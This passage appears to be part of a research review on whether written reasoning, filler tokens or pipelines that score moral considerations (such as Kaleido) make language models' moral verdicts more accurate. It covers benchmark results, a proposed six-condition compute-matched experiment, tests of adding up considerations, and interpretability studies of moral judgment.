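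Filler computation still differs from written reasoning. When DeepSeek solved equations with dots as filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when it answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Giving a direct predictor as many filler tokens as a pipeline writes therefore equalizes the amount of computation, but the two still perform different kinds of computation.

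General-knowledge tests are a little closer to moral judgment than arithmetic is. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) added filler to multiple-choice questions and found gains of up to 12.4 points, with smaller models usually gaining more. That was the largest gain across many combinations of model, filler type and length, so a typical gain would be lower. Long runs of padding tokens, one type of filler, severely reduced accuracy in three of the four models. Still, 12.4 points is more than the average gains of 3.6, 3.7 and 7.3 points from moral prompts in the 12-model study, so comparing those prompts with filler could substantially change how those gains are interpreted.

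### Where reasoning before the answer helps

Experiments on other tasks suggest how much written reasoning helps in general. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average performance was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count that 0.7-point difference as a success for reasoning, because reasoning uses more computation. They think a fair comparison would let the direct method use the same amount, for example by combining its answers to several prompts.

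One of the exceptions was Moral Scenarios, a section of the widely used MMLU exam, where reasoning improved results substantially. Each question requires two independent moral judgments, and Sprague and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the model combine the two answers. The benefit may therefore come from the question format, and might disappear if each act had its own question.

In their own tests, Sprague and colleagues split math and logic problems into planning a solution and carrying it out. Written reasoning helped mostly with the second step, and a separate solver program did that step better. Kaleido already uses a formula for the arithmetic, and adding eight numbers is easy. The hard part is producing good scores, and these results give little reason to expect that written reasoning would improve them.

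Reasoning can also lower accuracy. In 2024, Liu and colleagues looked for such cases among tasks that people do worse on when they think aloud. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), reasoning also hurt models' accuracy on three of these tasks: judging whether strings of letters fit an artificial grammar, recognizing faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. The last may matter most here because moral norms also have exceptions. A model that explains itself may state a general rule and then apply it too widely. But this is only an analogy, since the categories tested weren't moral ones.

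Worse performance on a learned pattern can be desirable if the pattern is a prejudice. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) follows up the work on artificial grammars by examining whether reasoning also changes models' results on tests of implicit bias, which may depend on the same kind of statistical learning. Reasoning reduced the bias, but not in every case. This improvement would count as a loss of accuracy if the models were scored against prejudiced labels.

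Newer models trained to reason at length also show mixed results. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, extended thinking helped with social intent, where the model has to look past the literal meaning of what someone said. It hurt on some questions about physics and the scope of words, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. Moral cases often depend on intent, so the gain on social intent is encouraging. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on what other people believe and want, and found that longer reasoning was associated with failure. Capping the length of the reasoning helped, as did making the model reason before it saw the answer options, because models tended to pick an option and work backward to justify it.

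The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy usually rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Extra computation alone doesn't easily explain the fall, since a network could ignore passes it doesn't need. Written text is harder to ignore, because a mistake stays in the context and affects later tokens. This argument isn't conclusive, because Brauer and colleagues found that very long runs of filler also reduced accuracy.

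### Instant and thinking modes on moral cases

In the most direct recent test on moral cases, Madur (May 2026) compared five models on 100 scenarios with reasoning off (instant mode) and on (thinking mode). In both modes, Madur prompted the models to give their verdict before their reasons, so only the hidden reasoning in thinking mode could influence the verdict.

Madur used Krippendorff's α to measure how much the five models agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. α was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. In instant mode, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 out of 10 in instant mode to 6.7 in thinking mode.

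Part of that rise probably comes from how Madur chose the scenarios. A scenario counted as disputed if the models disagreed in instant mode, and some of that disagreement was chance, so agreement on these scenarios would tend to rise in any second run. Four of the 79 unanimous scenarios gained a dissenter in thinking mode. Five models and 100 scenarios give 1,000 pairs of verdicts. Thinking added about 27 agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios and removed 16 on the others, a net change of about one percentage point. Running instant mode twice would show how much of this is noise. Madur also notes that the result for the disputed scenarios wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

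"Thinking" meant very different amounts of computation for different models.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per call | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

The two models that reasoned longest changed the most verdicts, but Gemini used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and changed far fewer verdicts. Gemini's instant mode still allowed minimal reasoning, so its two modes were more alike than those of the other models. The five models differ in too many ways to show how the effect depends on how long a model reasons.

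None of these figures measures accuracy, because the scenarios have no human labels. The models could agree more often because they all moved closer to people's judgments, or because they all learned similar arguments that most people reject. A changed verdict might be a correction or a new mistake. The closest thing to a measure of quality is consistency across versions of a case that differ only in details such as a person's race or religion. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three in 10 sets of versions in instant mode and one in 10 in thinking mode. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 both went from two to one, and the other two models stayed at one.

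### Whether the verdict depends on the reasons

Changing the content of the considerations should change a decomposed pipeline's verdict if the pipeline works by weighing them, but not if it works only by adding computation. Researchers have tested this on various tasks by removing, altering or moving the written reasoning.

The simplest test replaces a model's reasoning with filler tokens, which removes the content but keeps the extra computation. Brauer and colleagues recount that when earlier researchers replaced a commercial model's reasoning with periods, the model did no better than when it answered directly. Any benefit that model got from reasoning must therefore have come from the words. Given the newer results on filler tokens, this conclusion may not hold for today's largest models, at least in arithmetic.

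*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tests which steps of a response matter by estimating, after each one, how likely the model is to reach the right answer. Larger models and models in thinking mode did better mainly because more of their responses were likely to be right from the first step. Turning thinking on raised the share of such responses from 24% to 61%. If the models had worked out the answer while reasoning, we would expect more responses to start badly and then recover, but that increase was small.

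The same study ran a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 of the Reddit dilemmas in Scruples. When the prompt included a cue about the answer, such as an expert's opinion, the cue largely determined the verdict, and most responses contained no reasoning step that made a real difference to it. A model can therefore write reasons that have almost no effect on its verdict. A small model may be unusually easy to sway, so this doesn't show that moral reasoning usually has so little effect.

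A model's training can also determine what its reasons contain. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) studied how models judge emotion and morality when the prompt includes worked examples with reasoning. They argue that models fall back on reasoning learned in training, which changes little whatever the examples show. If so, adding annotators' reasons to a prompt may do little to bring a model's reasons closer to theirs.

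*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* provides the clearest evidence that the content of the reasoning matters for moral verdicts. In its experiment, six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios under four conditions. The models either followed four steps (identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from several perspectives, integrate) or answered in free form, and they either could draw on any ethical theory or had to use one that the prompt imposed, such as utilitarianism. The experiment measured the percentage of verdicts that matched the benchmark labels.

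| | Any theory | One imposed theory |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 60.8 | 53.4 |
| Free form | 53.8 | 54.0 |

The four steps added 7.0 points when models could use any theory and nothing when they had to stick to one theory. The four-step responses were presumably about as long in both cases, so if the extra tokens alone had produced the gain, it should have appeared in both.

Imposing a theory may itself lower accuracy, which could hide a gain from the extra computation. The score for that condition averages over five theories, including one that treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people, which may not be how annotators think. But free-form accuracy did not fall when the prompt imposed a theory, which counts against this explanation unless the models mostly ignored the instruction in their free-form answers. The design also doesn't hold response length constant and uses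 only 100 scenarios, though the pattern held for five of the six models.

Having a choice of theories made more difference than which theories the steps used. In a larger run with three models, accuracy was 63.8% when the same theory dominated all four steps and 61.8% when the dominant theory changed at every step. Keeping the same dominant theory was associated with accuracy 6.7 points higher for GPT-5 and slightly lower for Llama-3.3-70B.

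In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The models either reasoned and then decided, or decided and then gave reasons. On a measure of how consistently they saved the larger group when the groups differed in size, models scored 0.79 if they reasoned first and 0.64 if they decided first.

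The reasons also depended on when the model gave them. Those written before the decision appealed to consequences more often than to duties or fairness by five percentage points, while those written afterward did so by 23 points. Because a model explains itself differently after a decision than before it, reasons collected after a verdict are a poor guide to the considerations that a scoring pipeline should use.

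Reasons given beforehand also predicted choices better. Models that often mentioned the number of lives, for example, tended to save the larger group more consistently. But these are correlations across models. A more capable model might both mention the number of lives and save more of them, without the first causing the second. Samway and colleagues say they can't establish causes. They also scored choices by group size instead of human labels, so a higher score doesn't mean the models came closer to people's judgments.

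A model that scores considerations before giving a verdict can use about the same total computation as one that gives a verdict and then explains it. But tokens written after a verdict can't affect it. A compute-matched comparison therefore has to count the computation before the verdict, so a direct answer followed by an explanation isn't a valid control for a pipeline that scores considerations first.

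### An experiment with six conditions

One experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same model the same labeled cases in six ways. In this example, each case with its instructions takes 100 tokens, and listing and scoring eight considerations takes another 400. The measure of computation is the number of tokens the network processes for each case.

| Condition | What comes before the verdict | Cost |
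|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Nothing | 100 |
| Filler | 400 meaningless tokens | 500 |
| Votes | Nothing, but the model answers five wordings of the question | 500 |
| Free reasoning | 400 tokens of reasoning in the model's own way | 500 |
| Scored considerations | 400 tokens listing considerations with relevance and valence | 500 |
| Borrowed considerations | The 400 tokens of scores that the model wrote for another case | 500 |

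All six conditions together use 2,600 tokens per case. If two conditions give different verdicts on 15% of cases, about 1,300 cases are enough to detect a three-point difference in accuracy four times out of five. That comes to 3.4 million tokens, or $34 at $10 per million. A pipeline that scores each consideration in a separate call, as Kaleido does, would use more tokens, and the token budgets of the four control conditions would have to increase to match.

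Each vote needs a different wording of the question. When a model answers directly, it computes a probability for each label and samples its answer from them. Asking the same question five times would only recover the more likely label, which the researcher could have read from the probabilities the first time. Varying the wording can cancel errors caused by phrasing, as Delphi-Hybrid's paraphrases did for the query about genocide.

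In the last two conditions, the verdict has to be free. If it were bound, borrowed scores would produce the other case's verdict regardless of how the model interpreted them. With a free verdict, swapping the scores shows whether the model relies on them. Half the borrowed scores should come from cases with the same human label as the current case and half from cases with the opposite label. If accuracy is much higher with same-label scores than with opposite-label scores, the scores are influencing the verdict. If accuracy is the same with both, the model is ignoring them.

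Borrowed scores can also mislead a model that would otherwise have judged well, so the gap between the scored and borrowed conditions combines the benefit of the right considerations with the harm of the wrong ones. The filler condition is a neutral reference point. A second type of filler could imitate the style of reasoning without including anything about the case, like the examples in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), which consist of phrases such as "Let me think through this step by step."

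Researchers also need to make sure that the model doesn't reason in the direct condition. According to the survey of large reasoning models, some of them keep reasoning even when the prompt tells them to answer directly. Brauer and colleagues prevented this in one model by filling in an empty reasoning section before the model could start reasoning. Researchers should also fit each condition's cutoff on a separate set of labeled cases, to rule out gains that come only from one condition judging more leniently.

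The main explanations predict different results. Each entry is the expected change from the direct answer.

| Source of the gain | Filler | Votes | Free reasoning | Scored | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any extra computation before the verdict | Gain | None | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Errors that cancel across several answers | None | Gain | None | Gain | None or loss |
| Written reasoning of any kind | None | None | Gain | Gain | None or loss |
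| Scoring the relevant considerations | None | None | None or small gain | Largest gain | None or loss |

More than one explanation could be partly right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that accuracy was 70% for direct answers, 72% with filler, 72% with votes, 75% with free reasoning, 78% with scored considerations and 66% with borrowed ones. Scoring would then be eight points more accurate than answering directly. Free reasoning of the same length would account for five of those points, and filler for two of those five. Only the remaining three points would be evidence that the scoring structure helps, and the drop to 66% would confirm that the model was using the scores. If free reasoning also reached 78%, the gain would come from reasoning in general, and asking for scores would add only a record that people can inspect.

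The 12-model study covers the middle of this design but does not match output lengths. No study appears to have tried filler or borrowed considerations on moral cases with human labels, or to have given a direct predictor as many votes as a scoring pipeline's budget would allow. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) offers a useful template from outside ethics. It compares answering directly with two ways of reasoning first on four yes-or-no tasks with human labels from Netflix, such as whether a query is sensitive. It averages five runs per condition and also runs one reasoning model at low and high effort. Repeating the six conditions at two or three budgets in the same way would show whether the advantage of scoring grows with computation or disappears once free reasoning has a large enough budget.

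## Tests of the separate steps and of the sum

A pipeline's verdict accuracy depends on its list of considerations, its scores and its combination rule, so it doesn't show which step is weak. To find the weak step, researchers have asked people to rate the intermediate outputs. Kaleido's valences did well, but its relevance scores did poorly. A separate experiment on other models tested whether adding up scores reproduces an overall judgment.

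### How people rated Kaleido's outputs

Sorensen and colleagues first checked ValuePrism, the GPT-4 output that Kaleido was trained on. Three crowdworkers reviewed each consideration in a tenth of the dataset. All three approved 91% of the considerations and 87% of the valences. The average worker could have approved as many as 97% of the considerations, if only one worker objected to each of the rest.

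The researchers then tested five sizes of Kaleido on 700 considerations. Crowdworkers said whether each valence was correct. Eighteen people said whether each consideration was relevant to the situation, and the researchers correlated the share who said yes with the model's relevance score.

| Model | Valences judged correct | Correlation for relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Kaleido, 60 million parameters | 72.3% | 0.28 |
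| Kaleido, 220 million | 86.3% | 0.30 |
| Kaleido, 770 million | 90.3% | 0.31 |
| Kaleido, 3 billion (standard) | 92.0% | 0.30 |
| Kaleido, 11 billion | 92.6% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 93.1% | not reported |

On valence, the standard version scores only about a point below GPT-4, its teacher. Approval is a lenient standard, so 92% may somewhat overstate accuracy. That rate is also for single considerations. If errors were independent, all the valences in a list of eight would be right only 51% of the time (0.92⁸), although the summed verdict can often still be right despite one mistake.

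The relevance scores are much weaker, with a correlation of 0.30, which means that a straight-line fit to them explains only 9% of the variation in people's answers. Larger networks are 20 points better than the smallest one on valence but no better on relevance, so network size is probably not the problem. The problem is more likely that Kaleido learned to predict whether GPT-4 would mention a consideration. The test may also understate the scores' usefulness. If most of the 700 considerations came from GPT-4's own lists, few were plainly irrelevant, and such a narrow range of relevance lowers the correlation. The scores could reliably separate a relevant consideration, such as honesty, from a less relevant one, such as economic well-being, even if they fail to rank honesty against trust.

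A weighted sum needs that ranking. The table below uses invented numbers for the lie to protect a friend's feelings. The valences stay fixed and only the relevance scores change.

| Consideration | Valence | Product if all relevance scores are 1 | Relevance to people | Product with people's relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −0.8 | −0.80 | 0.6 | −0.48 |
| The friend's well-being | +0.7 | +0.70 | 1.0 | +0.70 |
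| Trust | −0.5 | −0.50 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Total | | −0.60 | | +0.12 |

With the same valences, the lie is judged wrong if every relevance score is 1, which is close to what Kaleido gave in the biking example, but acceptable if the relevance scores come from people. As with Dawes's linear models, poor weights matter mainly in close cases. They may be one reason why the verdicts match human labels at most 78% of the time, even though people approve of the valences 92% of the time.

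Even a perfect correlation wouldn't give the sum the right weights, because how many people find a consideration relevant is different from how much it counts. Almost everyone might agree that saving time is relevant to driving fast, but hardly anyone would let it outweigh a risk to someone's life. Kaleido has no separate score for importance. COMETH and SafetyAnalyst avoid this problem by fitting their weights to human judgments of whole cases.

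### Lists made in one pass and lists made by filtering

Sorensen and colleagues also tested how Kaleido makes its list. They trained a second 3-billion-parameter model on the same data to write the whole list in one pass, and ran Kaleido with parts of its filter removed or adjusted. For each of 200 situations, two crowdworkers compared the resulting list with GPT-4's. The percentages show how often the crowdworkers preferred the list to GPT-4's.

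| How the model made the list | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates, then filtering | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 8.2 |
| No relevance filter | 51.9 | 81.4 | 64.3 | 11.2 |
| No removal of near-duplicates | 50.0 | 60.5 | 52.9 | 8.2 |
| Filter set for longer lists | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 | 11.1 |
| Filter set for shorter lists | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 | 5.0 |
| One pass | 42.5 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 6.8 |

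The full method beats one-pass output by 13 points. With 400 judgments per method, each overall figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. List length is a likelier one, because the same system won only 39.0% of comparisons when its lists averaged five items. Linear interpolation between that result and the full method's gives a win rate of about 48% at 6.8 items, the one-pass model's average length. By this rough estimate, longer lists account for more than half of the 13 points, leaving about six for the method itself.

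The raters may have rewarded length even where it should not count. Removing the relevance filter raised Kaleido's win rate on accuracy from 58.9% to 64.3%, though the filter is meant to keep out irrelevant items. In a fairer comparison, with lists of about 11 items each, the filtered lists won 58.0% of comparisons and the unfiltered ones 51.9%, a suggestive gap of a little under two standard errors. Relevance scores that are too coarse to serve as weights may still be good enough to screen out bad candidates.

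Generating and checking 100 candidates also takes far more computation than writing one short list. A compute-matched control would have the one-pass model write many lists, merge them and remove the repeats. Crowdworkers rated only the lists, so the result doesn't show that filtering improves verdicts. To test that, a researcher could score both kinds of list with the same network, add up the scores and compare the resulting verdicts with human labels.

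Ratings are also a poor way to detect missing considerations. When Sorensen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to add anything that GPT-4 had left out, the crowdworkers made suggestions only 0.35% of the time. That could mean the lists were nearly complete, or that people rarely notice omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people check models' moral reasoning and found that participants detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. Participants' agreement with the reasoning also depended more on whether they accepted the verdict than on whether they had spotted an error.

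Comparing two independently written lists is a better check. Zhu and Lazar did this for 100 long dilemmas, using lists of criteria written by philosophers and by 11 models. They counted a point as missing only if a text-similarity measure and a language model both failed to find it in the other list. In total, the models' lists lacked 2,542 of the philosophers' points, or about 2.3 per list. Zhu and Lazar had picked dilemmas where such gaps seemed most common, so a model's list for a typical dilemma would lack fewer.

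The philosophers' lists missed more than twice as many of the models' points, 5,748 in all. But 2,559 of those concern practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, and have no valence for a pipeline to score. If we count only consequences, duties, rights and role obligations, which a pipeline can score, the models added 1,448 points and the philosophers 1,330, so the two sides were about equally incomplete.

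### Finding the relevant features among irrelevant ones

Kaleido's inputs are short phrases in which nearly every word matters, whereas real situations also include irrelevant details. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle such details. It divides moral competence into five parts: finding the morally relevant features, weighting them, giving a reason why each one matters, reaching an overall conclusion, and recognizing what further information would help.

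Six models and a group of laypeople answered questions about all five parts for 12 published vignettes. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one for each part. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any part, and four of the six did better at finding relevant features.

The second experiment used 12 new vignettes that scattered the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded wording that would point them out. This time, three models did significantly worse than laypeople at finding the features. The fitted scores imply that raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's features to a layperson's in about 41% of comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Flash's in 45% and DeepSeek Chat's in 47%. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from laypeople in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

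This would suggest that a pipeline's weakness is in its first two steps. But the second experiment changed several things at once. The vignettes were both noisier and new to the models, so part of the drop could come from the models not having seen them before. The researchers also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each vignette, which is a higher standard than an average person's answer.

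The raters were not very consistent either. On average, 73% of them agreed with the majority on which answer was better. Random choices would produce about 64%, given the eight or nine raters per comparison that the sample sizes imply. Professional philosophers scored no higher than laypeople on any part, which could mean that their answers were no better or that untrained raters couldn't recognize better answers.

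Newer models seem to identify morally relevant features more consistently. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then asked again after adding an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. A separate network turned each feature into a vector, and the researchers measured how closely the vectors matched. The average similarity between lists made before and after these additions was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

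The method checks only for stability, so a model that overlooked the same feature every time would pass. But a model that gave the same generic list for every case would fail, because its lists for unrelated cases would be as similar as its lists for the same case. A second run on the clean cases would also help by showing how much two lists differ when nothing has changed.

The noise did change how many features most models listed. The researchers interpret this as a change in format rather than moral content, which is reassuring if people will read the list but less so if a pipeline adds up the scores. If an irrelevant story leads the model to split "harm to the child" into three entries, this distorts the sum in the same way as Kaleido's repeated entries about the environment.

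Direct verdicts can shift too. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the rule-following action by more than 30% on average. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it, so the extra text may have mattered more than its mood. On 500 Norm Bank situations, unpleasant stories raised the probability that Qwen3-4B would answer "It's wrong" by more than 20%, while GPT-4.1's answers did not change significantly.

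The later study of lists used the same stories, but its stable lists came from much larger models than the 3- and 4-billion-parameter ones that produced the large shifts in verdicts. Model size could therefore explain why lists seem more stable than verdicts. When the researchers gave the list task to a model with half a billion parameters, the similarity between its lists fell to about the level for unrelated cases in several conditions. Testing both outputs on one model would show whether lists are more stable. If its lists stayed the same while its direct verdicts moved, binding the verdict to the list would make the verdict more robust.

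### Whether better reasoning goes with better verdicts

Most evaluations can't show whether good intermediate steps lead to accurate verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on models' moral competence. All but one scored verdicts, and 27 rated the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether the model's stated justification was the real basis for its verdict.

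*MoReBench* (2025) is the largest attempt to score the reasoning itself. For 1,000 dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote roughly 23,000 criteria for good reasoning, each weighted by importance. A language model marks which criteria a response meets. Across 14 models, the reasoning written before the answer met 52.7% of the criteria for identifying considerations and 47.9% of those for integrating them, which includes making reasonable trade-offs. It met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice.

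These averages suggest that models find it somewhat harder to integrate considerations than to identify them, but the benchmark barely separates the two skills. Across the 14 models, the published scores for the two have a correlation above 0.98. Both may depend on the same ability, or on how much text the model writes, since longer reasoning has more chances to meet any criterion. For several commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning.

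*MoReBench* also can't show whether reasoning scores correlate with verdict accuracy, because its dilemmas have no correct verdict. To check that the criteria don't favor one side, its designers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. This neutrality is necessary for a fair test of reasoning, but it also means that a response can score high with either verdict.

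The closest available comparison scores a model's reasoning and its final answer on the same criteria. Across models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.47 with a correction for length and 0.21 without it, and neither is statistically significant. Even two measures of reasoning from the same model are therefore only loosely related. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models nearly always justified their choices in the language of the highest stages of moral development, whatever their size or prompt. In some models, the justification didn't match the chosen action. If every model's reasoning gets about the same grade, the grade can't predict which model's verdicts are better.

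The grades also depend on how strictly the criteria are worded. Zhu and Lazar had language models review 11,450 of the experts' criteria and rewrite the 44% that were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. The same answers from 13 models then scored 89.3 on average, up from 70.9. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, rose from 69.7 to 89.0 and stayed ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which rose from 63.4 to 84.2. As with the lists of criteria, small models scored about as well as large ones, so the rewritten criteria may be too easy.

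A direct test would use cases with human labels and score each response twice, once for its considerations and once for its verdict. It would be most useful to compare responses from the same model, because this would hold general ability fixed.

### Adding up a person's acts

The combination rule needs its own test, because a pipeline with perfect scores would still fail if people don't combine considerations by adding. The most careful test so far, in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, added ratings of acts rather than scores for considerations. The sum of two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in models' ratings of people described by those acts.

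The researchers collected 229 descriptions of single acts. They repeatedly showed each of ten models two people, each described by one act, and asked which person was morally better. Each act started with an Elo rating of 1000 and gained or lost points after every comparison. In the standard Elo formula, the ratings predict how often A will beat B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A win raises a rating more if the formula had made it unlikely. The researchers then built 160 profiles of people described by two acts each, and rated the profiles in the same way. Finally, they fitted a straight line for each model:

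profile rating = β × (rating of act 1 + rating of act 2) + α

The 73% is an average over the ten models, which range from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash. Part of the remaining 27% is noise, because each rating is based on only about 15 comparisons. But the models tended to deviate from the line on the same profiles, and their deviations had an average correlation of 0.565. So a little over half of the unexplained variation, or about 15% of the total, seems to be a departure from addition that the models share.

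One cause is that models give extra weight to extreme acts. Suppose one person ran into a burning building to save a stranger but punched a friend in an argument, while another did two small favors. The average summed ratings for profiles of these two types were almost equal (2119 and 2120), but all ten models rated the profiles with the extreme virtue higher, by an average of 35 points. Under the Elo formula, a 35-point lead means a 55% chance of winning a comparison instead of 50%, so the effect is consistent but small. The effect remained when the researchers replaced the straight line with a curve and when they regrouped the profiles using people's ratings of how extreme each act was.

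Twenty-five people also chose between the profiles in ten pairs. In five pairs, one profile had a much higher sum, and in 91.2% of choices people picked the profile that the models rated higher. In the other five, the sums were nearly equal but one profile included an extreme virtue. All ten models rated the same profile higher in every pair, while people picked that profile 62.4% of the time (95% interval 48.8% to 76.0%).

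Which method matches people better on those five pairs depends on the measure. On each pair, a majority of people agreed with the models, so the models' overall judgments would score full marks against the majority's choices, and the sum, which treats the pairs as near ties, would score about half. But the sum better predicts how people split, because 62–38 is closer to a near tie than to a unanimous verdict. With five pairs and 25 people, neither result is firm.

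The study reviews earlier psychology experiments, which also found that people don't simply add up good and bad acts. When a person has done both, the worst deed counts most, and good deeds only partly make up for it. In several studies, an average described judgments of character better than a sum did. If someone who has done something heroic also does a small favor, the sum goes up but the average goes down. The study's own experiment couldn't distinguish between the two rules because every profile had exactly two acts.

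Summing the scores and averaging them give the same verdict in a pipeline with two labels and a cutoff at zero, because dividing by the number of considerations never changes the sign of the total. The choice matters when there is a neutral label, because ten mild considerations could add up to a strong verdict but average out to a neutral one.

Combining considerations about one act is probably harder than combining acts. The researchers paired acts from different areas of morality without connecting them, so one act was unlikely to change the meaning of the other. But considerations about a single act often interact, as when permission turns theft into borrowing. The researchers also asked a different question. An extreme act may get extra weight because it is strong evidence about someone's character, and that reason doesn't apply to judging whether a particular lie was wrong. The 73%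 is therefore a poor estimate of how well Kaleido's sum would reproduce people's verdicts, and may well be too high.

A closer test would vary the considerations within one act. People could judge a lie that only breaks trust, one that only spares someone's feelings, and one that does both. The researcher could then check whether the first two judgments predict the third.

### Inside a direct verdict

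A direct predictor might also weigh considerations internally without writing them down. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied the attention heads, which carry information between words, in 14 open models. They took pairs of phrases such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child", copied one head's output from the first phrase into the model's processing of the second, and measured how much the verdict changed. The ten heads they identified as most important for moral answers accounted for about the same share of the effect in judgments of manners, prudence, taste and evidence. (The ratio was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.) On 400 ETHICS scenarios, removing these heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable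 acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The models also represented which kind of standard was at stake, but removing that information weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that three models represent the style of moral reasoning separately from whether the judgment is favorable.

A shared pathway for evaluation is not evidence of weighing, because the same heads could carry either a total computed from honesty and kindness or a single learned association between "mocking" and "bad". The phrase pairs can't distinguish these possibilities, since each pair differs in only one standard and nothing has to be traded off. Detecting weighing would take cases with two opposing considerations, such as a kind lie. A researcher would strengthen the network's internal representation of one consideration and check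 whether the resulting change in the verdict depends on the strength of the other.
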